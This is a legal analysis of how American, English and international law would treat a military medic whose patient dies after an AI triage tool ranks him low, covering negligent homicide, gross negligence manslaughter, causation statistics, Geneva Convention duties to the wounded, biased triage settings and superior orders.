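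The practical argument suits a medic poorly, because a soldier who mishandles a grenade creates a danger, whereas a medic who reaches a bleeding man too late fails to remove one that someone else created. But the offence is not limited to dangerous equipment. Its elements, which the law firm Gonzalez & Waddington takes from the 2024 Manual, expressly include a failure to act.

English law has no equivalent of negligent homicide for a careless medic. It does have gross negligence manslaughter, and British service personnel can commit it abroad because the Armed Forces Act 2006 applies English criminal law to them wherever they serve. The House of Lords set out the modern test in *Adomako* (1994), a case about an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had become disconnected. As *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), explains,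 a prosecutor must prove five things:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. He negligently breached it.
3. It was reasonably foreseeable that the breach gave rise to a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. The breach caused the death.
5. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

The fifth requirement is hard to meet. In *Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal approved a jury direction that even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough". In 2016 it quashed the surgeon David Sellu's conviction, partly because the judge had not explained to the jury how much worse than a serious mistake Sellu's conduct had to be. Prosecutors also cannot add together several people's lapses, so if the medic, his supervisor and the person who configured the tablet were each slightly careless, none of them is guilty.

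| | Involuntary manslaughter (UCMJ) | Negligent homicide (UCMJ) | Gross negligence manslaughter (England) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Culpable negligence | Simple negligence | Exceptionally bad negligence |
| Foreseeability | Death a foreseeable result | Death a foreseeable result | Serious and obvious risk of death |
| Extra requirement | None | Harm to discipline or to the forces' reputation | None |
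| Maximum confinement | 10 years | 3 years | Life |

The American maximums are for an adult victim and come from two defence firms, Jordan UCMJ Law (*Article 119 Manslaughter*) and Bilecki Law Group. Negligent dereliction resulting in death also requires simple negligence and a causal link, but its maximum is only 18 months. An American prosecutor who can prove negligent homicide can therefore choose between two charges for much the same conduct. The prosecutor can also charge negligent homicide as an alternative to manslaughter, as prosecutors did in the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals case *United States v. Smith*.

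### What the defendant knew

English law is surprisingly lenient towards a professional who never looks at the evidence. In February 2012 the optometrist Honey Rose gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test at a Boots shop in Ipswich. Photographs of his retinas that an assistant had taken beforehand showed a swollen optic nerve. Any competent optometrist would have sent him to hospital urgently, but Rose recorded no concerns. Five months later Vincent died of a build-up of fluid in the brain, which surgeons could have treated at any time until the day he collapsed.

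A jury convicted the optometrist Honey Rose of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017). It held that a jury must assess the risk of death based on what the defendant knew at the time of the breach, not on what she would have learned by doing her job properly. According to AOP's *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017), Sir Brian Leveson accepted that a prudent optometrist would know she might miss signs of a deadly condition if she skipped a proper examination, but considered this very different from knowing that the signs existed.

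On this reasoning, a medic who never looks at the sixth casualty has a better defence than one who looks, sees that he is pale and confused, and keeps to the list. This gives medics an unfortunate incentive not to look. The court reasoned that otherwise every omitted blood test that might have revealed a fatal illness could be manslaughter.

*Rose* may protect a medic less than it protected an optometrist, because a man wounded in an explosion is much more likely to be about to die than a child at a routine eye test. The court also accepted that failing to act could be manslaughter if there had been other clear warnings, so a medic who ignored two soldiers shouting that their friend was turning grey could not rely on *Rose*. But a low ranking from a tool that had usually been right would make the risk less obvious.

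Vincent's photographs were on the shop's computer, but that did not mean Rose knew what they showed. By the same reasoning, a medic does not know about a rising pulse merely because the tablet recorded it on a screen he never opened. The shop's software kept no record of when anyone viewed the photographs. A triage tablet could easily keep one, and that record might be the most important exhibit at the trial.

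American law is less favourable to a medic who did not examine the casualty. The 1969 definition of culpable negligence required only that the act or omission "might foreseeably result in the death of another", even if death was not its natural and probable consequence. A prosecutor could therefore argue that failing to examine a blast casualty meets that test, whatever the medic knew about him.

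### When the system fails too

The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician whose suspension the Court of Appeal later restored, shows how a jury may treat failures by other people and equipment. Unlike Rose, she had alarming information. Six-year-old Jack Adcock arrived limp and unresponsive, with a fever but cold hands and feet, and an early blood test showed signs of shock. The prosecution's main expert eventually accepted that her first diagnosis, a stomach bug, was not negligent until she had that result.

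Hadiza Bawa-Garba's lawyers pointed out that the hospital's computer failure had delayed other blood results for more than five hours. She had worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break and had other sick children to treat. A nurse had turned off her patient Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her. The jury convicted her anyway, and the court gave her a two-year suspended sentence. In *Hadiza Bawa-Garba v The Queen* (2016), the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal, though her arguments there were mainly about causation.

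A jury can therefore weigh systemic failings, but they do not prevent a conviction. CPS guidance requires prosecutors to consider working conditions when deciding whether negligence was gross. Poor training is also relevant to that decision, but not to whether the medic breached his duty. A faulty tablet should help a medic's defence most if he had no other way to know the soldier was in danger, and much less if the soldier was plainly deteriorating in front of him.

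### Two Navy surgeons

American prosecutors have tried military doctors for manslaughter, with little lasting success. Commander Donal Billig was head of heart surgery at the naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland. In 1986 a court-martial convicted him of two counts of involuntary manslaughter, one of negligent homicide and 18 of dereliction of duty, and sentenced him to four years' confinement. Two years later, in *United States v. Billig*, the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review weighed the evidence itself, as the law then required, and set aside every conviction.

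The three deaths raised different problems:

- Lieutenant Colonel Kas, 67, bled from the place where Billig had put a drain in his heart. Experts on both sides said that this type of drain was risky but acceptable. The court declined to replace a surgeon's choice of an accepted technique with its own. Nobody had performed an autopsy, and the heart tissue had torn again after a repair, so weak tissue was a likelier cause of the bleeding than bad stitching.
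- Petty Officer Estep, 66, died after surgeons had attached large veins to much smaller arteries. The mismatch may have contributed to his death, but defence experts considered it good practice, and the government's main expert did not object to it either.
- Major Grubb, 73, had a potentially lethal level of potassium in his blood shortly before his heart stopped. One prosecution expert blamed narrowed grafts, while defence experts blamed the potassium. The court could not tell who was right.

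Another surgeon, Dr Haggerson, had done the stitching in Estep's and Grubb's operations while Billig supervised. The court thought the prosecutors had listed Haggerson's failings and simply treated Billig as guilty of them. It said the Navy could hold a supervisor administratively responsible for everything in his operating theatre, but criminal guilt required personal fault that caused the death.

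The judges also disliked how the trial had used the "standard of care". No witness could define it, yet the military judge told the court members that any violation was simple negligence. The members could then infer from the death that somebody must have fallen short. Triage carries the same danger, because a soldier's death can make his low ranking look obviously wrong. Prosecutors should have to identify what the medic failed to do, such as asking the soldier a question during a free minute.

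The court expressed "distaste" for convicting doctors over simple negligence but did not decide whether the law allowed it. Prosecutors can therefore still rely on *Kick* against a medic, although his lawyer could quote much of *Billig* in his defense.

Lieutenant Commander Muhammad Ansari's mistake was much easier to identify. The legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces the opinion in *United States v. Ansari* (1983). In March 1979 Ansari, a urologist at a naval hospital near Chicago, operated on Sergeant First Class Robert Stege for infertility. He meant to cut a small vein from the testicle but instead cut the main vein returning blood from the left leg. One expert put the odds of such a mistake at 1 in 10,000. Stege developed kidney and breathing problems and died almost six weeks later.

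A court-martial convicted Ansari of involuntary manslaughter, reprimanded him and fined him $2,000. The appeal court overturned the manslaughter finding because the military judge had explained reasonable doubt incorrectly and witnesses disagreed about what had killed Stege. It held that the members might have rejected even negligent homicide if they had heard a correct explanation. But nobody disputed that Ansari had cut the wrong vein, so the court substituted a finding of dereliction and left the reprimand and fine in place.

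These two cases show that exercising medical judgement does not exempt doctors from criminal law. Billig's choices were defensible, but Ansari's mistake was so plain that no reasonable surgeon would have defended it. Most triage disputes will be closer to Billig's case, though a medic who had a quiet quarter of an hour and never looked at a casualty would be closer to Ansari. The prosecutor would still have to prove the cause of death, which was never settled in Ansari's case.

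### Would prompt treatment have saved him?

Suppose that 70% of soldiers with the injury in the worked case survive if a medic treats them at once, and 45% survive if he treats them sixth. Of 100 such soldiers treated sixth, 55 die. With immediate treatment, only 30 of the 100 would have died. If nobody who survives the delay would have died under prompt treatment, the delay killed 25 of the 55:

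(55 − 30) / 55 ≈ 45%

On these figures, the soldier in the worked case was slightly more likely to be one of the 30 who would have died anyway than one of the 25. A prosecutor with no other evidence could not prove that he was one of the 25 even on the balance of probabilities, let alone beyond reasonable doubt.

The result depends on the assumption that prompt treatment never kills anyone who would have survived the wait. Suppose instead that prompt treatment would have killed five of the 45 who survived the wait, for instance through complications of early surgery. Since 70 of the 100 still survive prompt treatment, 30 of those 70 must come from the 55 who died after waiting. The delay then caused 30 of the 55 deaths, or about 55%. That passes the civil standard but is still far below the criminal one.

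In 2020, the English Court of Appeal quashed Ceon Broughton's manslaughter conviction because an expert's estimate that his girlfriend had a 90% chance of survival with medical help was not enough to prove causation, as Rasiah (2024) explains in *Causation in homicide*. Broughton had failed to get medical help for his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, after she took drugs he had supplied at a music festival in 2017. Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, quotes the court's comparison with an operation that carries a 10% risk of death. Patients and doctors could call the chances of survival very good, but "none could be sure".

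When 55 out of 100 soldiers die after waiting for treatment, the delay accounts for 90% of those deaths only if prompt treatment would have saved about 95 of the 100. Few serious abdominal wounds on a battlefield are likely to be that survivable, even with prompt treatment.

According to 2 Hare Court (2020), the prosecutors in Broughton's case wanted the jury to apply an easier test by asking whether negligence had deprived the victim of a significant or substantial chance of survival. They said many medical cases would otherwise be impossible to prosecute. Their test had some support in practice, since a jury direction reproduced in an earlier handout, *Causation in homicide* (2020), had treated the loss of a significant chance as a cause of death.

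The prosecutors were right that the strict test makes convictions difficult, but their alternative, the lost-chance test, would have been worse. All 55 dead soldiers in the example lost a substantial chance of survival when they had to wait. If each had a different, grossly negligent medic, all 55 medics would be convicted of homicide under the lost-chance test, although 30 of the soldiers would have died anyway.

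A prosecutor could also argue that the delay caused soldiers to die significantly sooner, which is also homicide. The Court of Appeal approved this approach in Bawa-Garba's case. Suppose that prompt treatment could not have saved 30 of the 55 soldiers, but ten of those 30 would have lived for several more weeks with it. The delay then shortened 35 of the 55 lives, or about 64%. A few extra hours of life of no real quality would not count.

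### From the average soldier to this one

The 45% figure covers a group that includes both minor tears and hopeless injuries. Evidence about the dead soldier may place him in a narrower group with very different chances. The following figures are also invented.

| Injury found after death | Survive if treated at once | Survive if treated sixth | Share of deaths due to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown abdominal bleeding | 70% | 45% | 25 of 55 (45%) |
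| Slow bleeding from the spleen, with blood and a surgeon nearby | 98% | 60% | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Torn major vessel, with no surgeon within reach | 10% | 5% | 5 of 95 (5%) |

An autopsy could distinguish the second injury from the third. The prosecutor would also need flight records showing that a helicopter was available, and evidence that blood was in stock and a surgeon was free. Even 95% might not satisfy a court, but a trauma surgeon who could rule out the remaining risks for this soldier might persuade it.

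Readings from the tablet could show when the soldier became impossible to save. Negligence after that point could not have caused the death. At Bawa-Garba's trial, the prosecution's expert could not rule out that Jack had passed this "point of no return" by mid-afternoon, partly because nobody had been monitoring his oxygen. A triage tablet with minute-by-minute pulse readings would reduce this doubt, which might help the prosecution or the defence.

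The court must also subtract any delay that was not the medic's fault. Suppose he spent the first ten minutes properly treating a man with a bleeding thigh and became careless only afterwards. If the soldier's chance of survival fell from 70% to 60% in that time, 40 out of 100 such soldiers would have died even with good care from then on. The careless part of the delay accounts for 15 of the 55 deaths, or about 27%.

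In Version 2, the strongest evidence of the medic's fault may also weaken the proof of causation. The paler and more confused the soldier was, the worse it was to ignore him, but the less likely it is that treatment would have saved him.

### Why a medic may let someone wait

Treating the bleeding soldier first would have delayed the five casualties ahead of him. In the example, moving from sixth place to first raises his chance of survival by 25 percentage points. If the delay lowers the other five's chances by an average of more than five points each, the move causes more expected deaths than it prevents. A court that considers only the dead man's chances will miss this effect on the others.

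The deaths that the medic avoided elsewhere do not affect causation, because they do not change what killed this soldier, but they are relevant to whether the medic was negligent. He owed a duty of care to all eight casualties, but no competent medic can treat eight people at once. If he had a sound medical reason for treating the others first, he did not breach his duty to the soldier who waited, and the killing was not unlawful.

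A legal document published by the Gosport Independent Panel, which investigated deaths at an English hospital, lists four states of mind that may show gross negligence, including foreseeing the risk of death and intending to run it. A medic who moves on from an expectant casualty does this, but he acts lawfully if he has good reason to move on.

The other seven casualties justify leaving the soldier untreated only until the medic has the time and means to help him. The medic must also reconsider his decision if the soldier's condition changes. His reason for withholding treatment must be medical. Triage is no defence for a medic who leaves a man to die because he dislikes him, and if the man is a wounded enemy, the omission may be a war crime.

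Letting a patient wait is also different from killing him. In 2004 Captain Rogelio Maynulet, an American officer in Iraq, shot a badly wounded driver after a medic had said that the man could not be saved. A court-martial convicted him of assault with intent to commit voluntary manslaughter. The medic's opinion did not justify the shot, and an "expectant" label on a tablet would not have justified it either.

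It is harder to say whether a medic may take equipment away from one patient to save another. Removing the only ventilator from a man who needs it looks more like killing than never giving it to him, though doctors often regard the two as morally equivalent. A tool that keeps updating its ranking could create this problem by moving a new arrival above someone whose treatment has begun. A medic would be wise not to take the new ranking as permission to stop that treatment.

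### The medic on trial

In Version 1, nothing visible contradicted the ranking, and the medic should not be guilty of any of the three offences. Even if he was careless in never looking at the soldier, looking would probably have changed nothing, so a prosecutor could not prove that his carelessness caused the death.

A prosecutor has a credible case on fault in Version 2, where the soldier was pale and confused and his pulse was rising. If the medic had time to check him and did not, an American court-martial could find simple negligence, which is enough for negligent homicide. Culpable negligence is less likely unless the medic noticed the signs or ignored warnings from others. In England, *Rose* would probably protect a medic who never saw the signs. A medic who saw them but trusted the tablet could still argue that his mistake was serious but not exceptionally bad. In both countries,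 the prosecutor would need strong evidence about this soldier's injury to prove that the delay killed him. Without it, dereliction is the only realistic charge in an American court-martial.

In Version 4, the tool ranked the soldier first and the medic overrode it. The causation problem is the same, but the medic may be in a weaker position on fault than the medic in Version 2 who never looked, because he knew the tool had ranked the soldier as the most urgent casualty. Under CPS guidance, deliberately overriding a system that was designed to be safe and has proven safe may also be evidence of a serious breach. No triage tool has yet proven safe on the battlefield. If one does, a medic will need a better reason to override it than he needs now.

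## When is withholding care from the wounded a war crime?

A dereliction or homicide case depends mainly on how careful the medic was. In a war crimes case, it matters just as much why one casualty waited while others got treatment. A medic obeys the law of war if he passes over a dying man because five others need treatment more urgently, but he breaks it, and may commit a war crime, if he does so because of the man's uniform. A triage tool complicates this question because the medic may not know why it ranked the man sixth.

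### The duty to care for the wounded

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 covers wounded and sick soldiers in wars between states. The side that has them in its power must treat them humanely and care for them, without adverse distinction based on nationality, race, sex, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Nobody may wilfully leave them without medical care, and only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one before another.

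Under the First Geneva Convention, a soldier counts as wounded if he needs medical care and refrains from hostile acts, however slight the injury, according to the 2016 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (Chinese edition, *《日内瓦第一公约》评注*, 2022). A man with a shattered leg who keeps shooting does not count. Each side must care for its own wounded and the enemy's to the same standard.

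The ICRC also divides the duty into humane treatment and medical care. Humane treatment is an absolute minimum, whatever the shortages. Medical care is a duty to do what the circumstances allow, so a rich army owes its casualties more than a poor one, and a field hospital owes more than a medic under fire. Even an ordinary soldier can usually give first aid. A casualty with fatal wounds should still get pain relief, so an "expectant" label never ends the duty.

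Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a civil war to collect and care for the wounded. Additional Protocol I sets more detailed rules for wars between states. Its Article 10 requires that the wounded receive the care they need as fully and quickly as practicable, and only medical grounds may justify distinctions between them. Article 11 forbids any unjustified act or omission that endangers the health of people in enemy hands or detained because of the war.

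None of this entitles a prisoner to be treated first. If he has a broken wrist and seven soldiers are bleeding, medics can lawfully treat him last.

### A state's breach and a person's crime

The Conventions bind states, and a state can break them without anyone committing a crime. For example, a state that sends its army to war with hardly any doctors may breach its duty to the wounded even if every medic does his best.

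In claims arising from the 1998 to 2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Ethiopian prisoners testified that Eritrean soldiers had not cleaned or bandaged their wounds after capture, which led to infections. Eritrea replied that its troops had given basic first aid as soon as they could. The ICRC reports that the claims commission judged early care in light of harsh battlefield conditions and front-line troops' limited training and equipment, and found no general breach at that stage. But the commission held that poverty does not excuse a state from providing a minimum standard of care. The commission could order one state to pay the other, but it could not convict anyone.

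A person commits a war crime only if their conduct and state of mind fit the definition of a particular offence. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute a short list of "grave breaches", including wilful killing, inhuman treatment, and wilfully causing great suffering or serious injury. Article 12 forbids leaving the wounded without care, but the list does not name this as a separate breach, so a prosecutor must show that the neglect amounted to one of the listed crimes. States must also suppress lesser violations, for which military discipline may be enough.

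### The possible charges

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), includes the same three grave breaches. Additional Protocol I adds another in Article 11(4), and the US War Crimes Act has its own definitions for civil wars.

| Charge | Who has protection | Is an omission enough? | Mental state | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful killing (Rome Statute) | Wounded enemies, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands; a side's own wounded are disputed | Probably, if there was a duty to act | Intent, or awareness that death will follow in the ordinary course of events | Death |
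| Inhuman treatment (Rome Statute) | The same | Probably | The same test, for suffering | Severe pain or suffering |
| Wilfully causing great suffering or serious injury (Rome Statute) | The same | Probably | The same test, for suffering or injury | Great suffering or serious injury |
| Article 11(4) of Additional Protocol I | Anyone in the power of a side other than his own | Yes, expressly | Wilful, generally taken to include recklessness | Serious danger to health |
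| US War Crimes Act, wars between states | As in the Geneva Conventions | As in the Conventions | "Wilful", which the Act does not define | Depends on the grave breach |
| US War Crimes Act, civil wars | People taking no active part in the fighting, including the wounded | Unclear | Intent | Death, serious injury or serious suffering, depending on the charge |

Negotiators dropped a draft article on omissions from the Rome Statute in 1998, so the Statute has no general rule on them. A commentary from the Case Matrix Network, an online legal reference service, takes the Statute's word "conduct" to cover both acts and omissions. That seems right for medical care, where the Geneva Conventions impose a clear duty to act. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a precedent in 1998 when it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, of wilfully causing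 great suffering, partly because prisoners lacked adequate food, water and medical care.

Article 11(4) of Additional Protocol I best fits cases of neglected patients. The prosecutor must prove that the omission seriously endangered the prisoner's health, but not that he died or that the delay killed him. This avoids the causation problem that makes homicide so hard to prove after triage. The ICC cannot try this offence because the Rome Statute does not include it, but national courts can if their own law allows it. Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957 covers the offence. The US War Crimes Act does not, because the United States never ratified the Protocol.

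The maximum sentence under the War Crimes Act is life imprisonment, or death if the victim dies. American prosecutors brought the first charges under it only in 2023, against four men fighting for Russia in Ukraine. The US military usually charges its own members with ordinary offences under the UCMJ, so an American medic is more likely to be charged with murder, manslaughter or dereliction than with a war crime.

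The ICC is also unlikely to try a single medic. It takes cases only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with them genuinely, and its Statute directs it particularly towards war crimes committed as part of a plan or policy or on a large scale. A setting installed on every triage tablet in an army looks much more like a policy than one medic's bad decision does.

### Does "wilful" include recklessness?

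Suppose a medic sees that a captured soldier is pale and thinks he may be bleeding internally, but decides to take the risk and bandages a comrade's cut hand first. The medic does not want the prisoner to die and is not sure that he will. Whether the medic could be guilty of wilful killing depends on a legal question that has been disputed for decades.

The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but not gross negligence, as sufficient for wilful killing. In the Čelebići case, a guard, Esad Landžo, beat an elderly prisoner, Boško Samoukovic, with a plank about a metre long, and the prisoner died within half an hour. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges treated this "complete disregard for the consequences" as wilful killing, even though Landžo may have shown some remorse by asking a doctor to cure the man.

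This precedent is of limited use against a medic. For several of the killings at Čelebići, the judges required an intent to kill, or to inflict serious injury in reckless disregard of human life. Landžo and the other guards meant to hurt their victims and did not care whether they died. The medic with the pale prisoner does not mean to injure him, so a court would have to extend the reasoning from violence to neglect before it could convict the medic.

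At the ICC, the starting point is Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, a defendant must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The judges initially disagreed about what that covers:

- In January 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, pre-trial judges held that it included *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept close to recklessness, which means foreseeing that a result may follow and accepting it.
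- In September 2008, as Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, describes, pre-trial judges in the Katanga case did not rely on the concept or discuss whether it had a place in Article 30.
- In June 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, pre-trial judges at the ICC (2009) rejected it and required the result to be virtually certain.

Lubanga's trial judges also rejected *dolus eventualis* in 2012, and the Appeals Chamber adopted the standard of virtual certainty in 2014.

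The ICC would probably acquit the medic with the pale prisoner of wilful killing. Prosecutors could argue that Article 30, which applies "unless otherwise provided", is displaced by the word "wilful" in the definition of the crime, since the Yugoslavia tribunal read the same word as including recklessness. But the ICC's Elements of Crimes set out no special mental state for causing the death, and in that case Article 30 applies. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

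National courts may take a different view, especially if they apply customary international law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that the judgments of international tribunals show that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general. He seems right to do so, because a tribunal's judgment can be good evidence of what states accept but does not replace their acceptance. The case for including recklessness is stronger under Additional Protocol I, because the 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol expressly includes it in "wilful" and excludes ordinary negligence. A British court could therefore plausibly convict the medic under Article 11(4).

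The two tests may also differ less in practice than in theory. The Case Matrix Network suggests that evidence of *dolus eventualis* may often satisfy the "ordinary course of events" test. A medic who sees bright blood pumping from a prisoner's thigh and walks away cannot easily claim he thought death was only possible. The difference matters more with hidden bleeding, where a medic may suspect, but not know, that the prisoner will die.

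A medic who labels a prisoner expectant and treats others first is not a war criminal merely because the prisoner was certain to die. The prosecutor must also show that the medic had no urgent medical reason for that decision.

### Can the victim be on the medic's own side?

In most versions of the worked case, the dead soldier belonged to the medic's own army. Article 12 protects him, but it is less clear whether neglecting him can be a war crime.

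Under the traditional view, withholding care from a wounded member of one's own forces is not a war crime. After the Second World War, Dutch courts tried a German army doctor named Pilz for denying medical help to a wounded Dutchman who had joined the German army and was trying to escape from it. In 1950 the courts held that this was not a war crime, because the victim belonged to Pilz's own army and his treatment was a matter for German law. The Special Court for Sierra Leone took a similar view in 2009, holding that the law of armed conflict does not protect fighters from violence by their own side.

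The ICC's Appeals Chamber disagreed in 2017 in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander accused of crimes including the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in his own group. It held that victims are not automatically excluded from protection against those crimes because they belong to the same force as the perpetrator. It also noted that the First Geneva Convention protects a side's own wounded. The ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016) similarly argues that, in civil wars, soldiers should keep the protection of common Article 3 even when their own side abuses them.

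The newer view fits Article 12 better, since a bleeding soldier needs care whoever his medic is. But Ntaganda's case concerned sexual violence, which can never have a military justification, and the ICC has not yet applied the reasoning in that case to a medic who neglected a comrade. Additional Protocol I also supports the traditional view, because Article 11(4) covers only people in the power of a side other than their own. In any case, a medic who carelessly neglected a comrade would far more likely be tried by court-martial.

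### The children's home at Velpke

Courts have convicted people of war crimes for neglect alone. One of the clearest examples is the case of the children's home in Velpke, Germany, which a British military court tried in Brunswick in March and April 1946. The main record is *Trial of Heinrich Gerike and Seven Others*.

In 1944 Polish women were doing forced labour on nearby farms, and local officials complained that caring for babies slowed the women's work. Heinrich Gerike, the district's Nazi leader, set up a home for the babies in a corrugated iron hut with no running water, electric light or telephone. The authorities took the babies from their mothers, by force if necessary. Valentina Bilien, a former schoolteacher with no experience of running a clinic for infants, became matron against her will. Gerike told her not to send any child to hospital or back to its mother. More than 80 babies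 died in six months. Doctors recorded most of the deaths as due to general weakness, dysentery and intestinal illness.

The court sentenced Gerike and his administrator, Georg Hessling, to death, and Bilien to 15 years in prison. Hessling had visited at least monthly and knew how many babies were dying. One witness said he had stopped Bilien from returning children to their mothers.

The village doctor, Richard Demmerick, is the defendant whose case is closest to a medic's. Nobody had officially instructed him to look after the babies, but he began visiting the home in September 1944 and treated those who were ill. Later he treated only the babies Bilien brought to him, and went to the home only to sign death certificates. He said his large practice left him no time to visit or to write letters of protest. The prosecutor argued that by treating the babies he had assumed responsibility for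 them, and the court sentenced him to ten years.

By contrast, the court acquitted the mayor and the leading Nazi in the village, although both knew about the conditions and the Nazi leader had once telephoned Gerike about the deaths. The court gave no detailed reasons, but the verdicts fit the prosecutor's distinction between people who had taken on the babies' care and people who had merely failed to intervene. A medic who has taken charge of eight casualties is plainly in the first group.

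Between 350 and 400 babies died in a similar home run by Volkswagen while Hans Körbel was the doctor in charge, according to an official announcement reproduced by CBS News. Another British court sentenced him to death in 1946. *Trial of Heinrich Gerike and Seven Others* also records that the legal adviser at Körbel's trial told the court that it could convict for either deliberate or grossly negligent neglect, and that the difference affected only the sentence.

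These cases show that a doctor can commit a war crime by doing nothing. They are weaker authority on the mental state required, because the prosecutors took their test from English manslaughter law and the ICC's current test is stricter. The facts were also far worse than a triage mistake. Körbel and Demmerick had months to notice that the babies kept dying, whereas a medic may have only half an hour, with seven other patients to care for.

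### A tool set to favour one side

DARPA's In the Moment research includes two attributes that could conflict with Article 12 if an army used them to rank real casualties. They are affiliation focus (favouring one's own unit) and merit focus (favouring patients less to blame for the situation). McVay and colleagues report that software adjusted to a target level of either attribute matched that target significantly better than unadjusted software did, so an army could build a tool with such a setting. Studying these preferences in simulated decisions is lawful and harms nobody.

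Ranking casualties by unit is unlawful even as a tie-break. If two casualties have equally urgent wounds, a medic may start with the nearer one. But if the tool always puts the medic's side first in a tie, enemy casualties will be treated later each time for a non-medical reason. The rule also applies within one army, since a soldier from another battalion has the same right to treatment as the medic's friends.

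The law also forbids ranking casualties by blame. If one of the eight casualties threw the grenade that wounded the other seven, and his wounds are the most urgent, he should be treated first. Enemy soldiers who fight lawfully commit no crime by fighting. A man suspected of a war crime still has a right to medical care, and punishing him is up to a court, after a trial.

Whoever deliberately chooses one of these settings intends enemies to wait longer. That is enough for a breach of Article 12, but for wilful killing at the ICC he must also intend their deaths or be virtually certain that some will die. The number of prisoners then becomes important. Suppose that the setting raises each wounded prisoner's risk of death by two percentage points, independently of the others. For a medic with one prisoner, the extra risk is 2%, which is nowhere near virtual certainty. If the army uses the tool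 on 500 wounded prisoners, the probability that it causes at least one extra death is:

1 − 0.98^500 ≈ 99.996%

The expected number of extra deaths is ten. An official who knew these figures could be virtually certain that his choice would kill someone. Not knowing who would die should not excuse him, because a person who leaves poisoned food in a market is a murderer whoever eats it. But causation would be difficult to prove. Statistics might show that about ten prisoners died because of the setting without identifying any of them, and no international court seems to have convicted anyone of wilful killing on that basis.

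The medic who follows the ranking may know nothing about the setting. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. An official who used unsuspecting medics to carry out his plan to deny prisoners care could therefore be guilty as the main offender, if he had enough control over what they did.

### A tool that learned to rank enemies lower

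A tool can also disadvantage prisoners without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train it to predict who will need a blood transfusion, using records of who received one. If medics in the past gave blood to their own soldiers more readily, the software will underestimate prisoners' need for blood. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar fault in an American health care algorithm. It used past spending as a measure of illness, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less.

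If nobody knows about the fault, nobody has the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. The developers may have been careless in not testing how the software ranks wounded prisoners, but neither the ICC nor the Yugoslavia tribunal treats negligence as enough for wilful killing. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the defendant lacked the required mental state. A medic who thinks he is following a medical ranking has made that kind of mistake. The state he serves may still have breached its duty of care if reasonable testing would have revealed the fault.

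The position changes once someone finds out. Suppose an analyst reports that the tool consistently ranks prisoners too low, and the officer in charge reads the report but keeps the tool in use. The officer's original error can now become intent or knowledge, but only if four things are true:

1. He understands that the tool is putting prisoners lower for a non-medical reason.
2. He knows that deaths or severe suffering will follow in the ordinary course of events.
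3. He has the power to correct the tool, restrict it or stop its use.
4. He leaves it as it is anyway, without a lawful reason.

The accused must personally have the guilty mind that the crime requires. A medic who never saw the report of the fault does not know what it says merely because it was stored on an army server. A prosecutor also cannot prove this state of mind by combining one person's knowledge of the fault with another's knowledge of how many prisoners are wounded.

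Keeping a faulty tool for a while may be the right decision. Suppose that 60 out of 100 wounded prisoners survive when medics sort casualties without software, 65 survive with the faulty tool, and 70 would survive with a corrected one. If the faulty tool were switched off before the correction was ready, five more would die. An officer who keeps it running while engineers fix it, and tells medics to examine prisoners themselves in the meantime, has a good medical reason. His reason is much weaker if the correction is ready and he delays it for a year because he does not care about prisoners.

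Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts go further by treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and holding people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They write mainly about software that selects targets, but their proposal would also make it easier to convict the officer who kept the faulty tool. However, knowing that a tool makes an outcome more likely is a much lower threshold than being virtually certain that the outcome will happen. The Rome Statute also requires an ordinary accessory to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and it forbids judges to extend crimes by analogy. States could amend the Statute to allow this, but judges would find it hard to adopt the proposal on their own.

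### Superior orders

A medic who follows a biased ranking may say that his commander ordered him to. In the trials after the Second World War, such orders were at most a reason for a lighter sentence. In October 1945, an American military commission tried seven staff of the Hadamar sanatorium in Germany who had taken part in killing more than 400 Polish and Russian patients by injection. *The Hadamar Trial* (1947), published by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, records that they pleaded superior orders, coercion and necessity, and that the military commission convicted all seven.

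Article 33 of the Rome Statute is slightly more lenient. Superior orders can excuse a war crime, but only if the defendant had a legal duty to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. They never excuse genocide or crimes against humanity.

An order to "follow the tablet" would normally meet the conditions for the defence of superior orders. Nothing about the order suggests that prisoners will suffer, and a medic who does not know about the setting has no reason to think it unlawful. He hardly needs the defence, because without that knowledge he would probably lack the intent required for a war crime.

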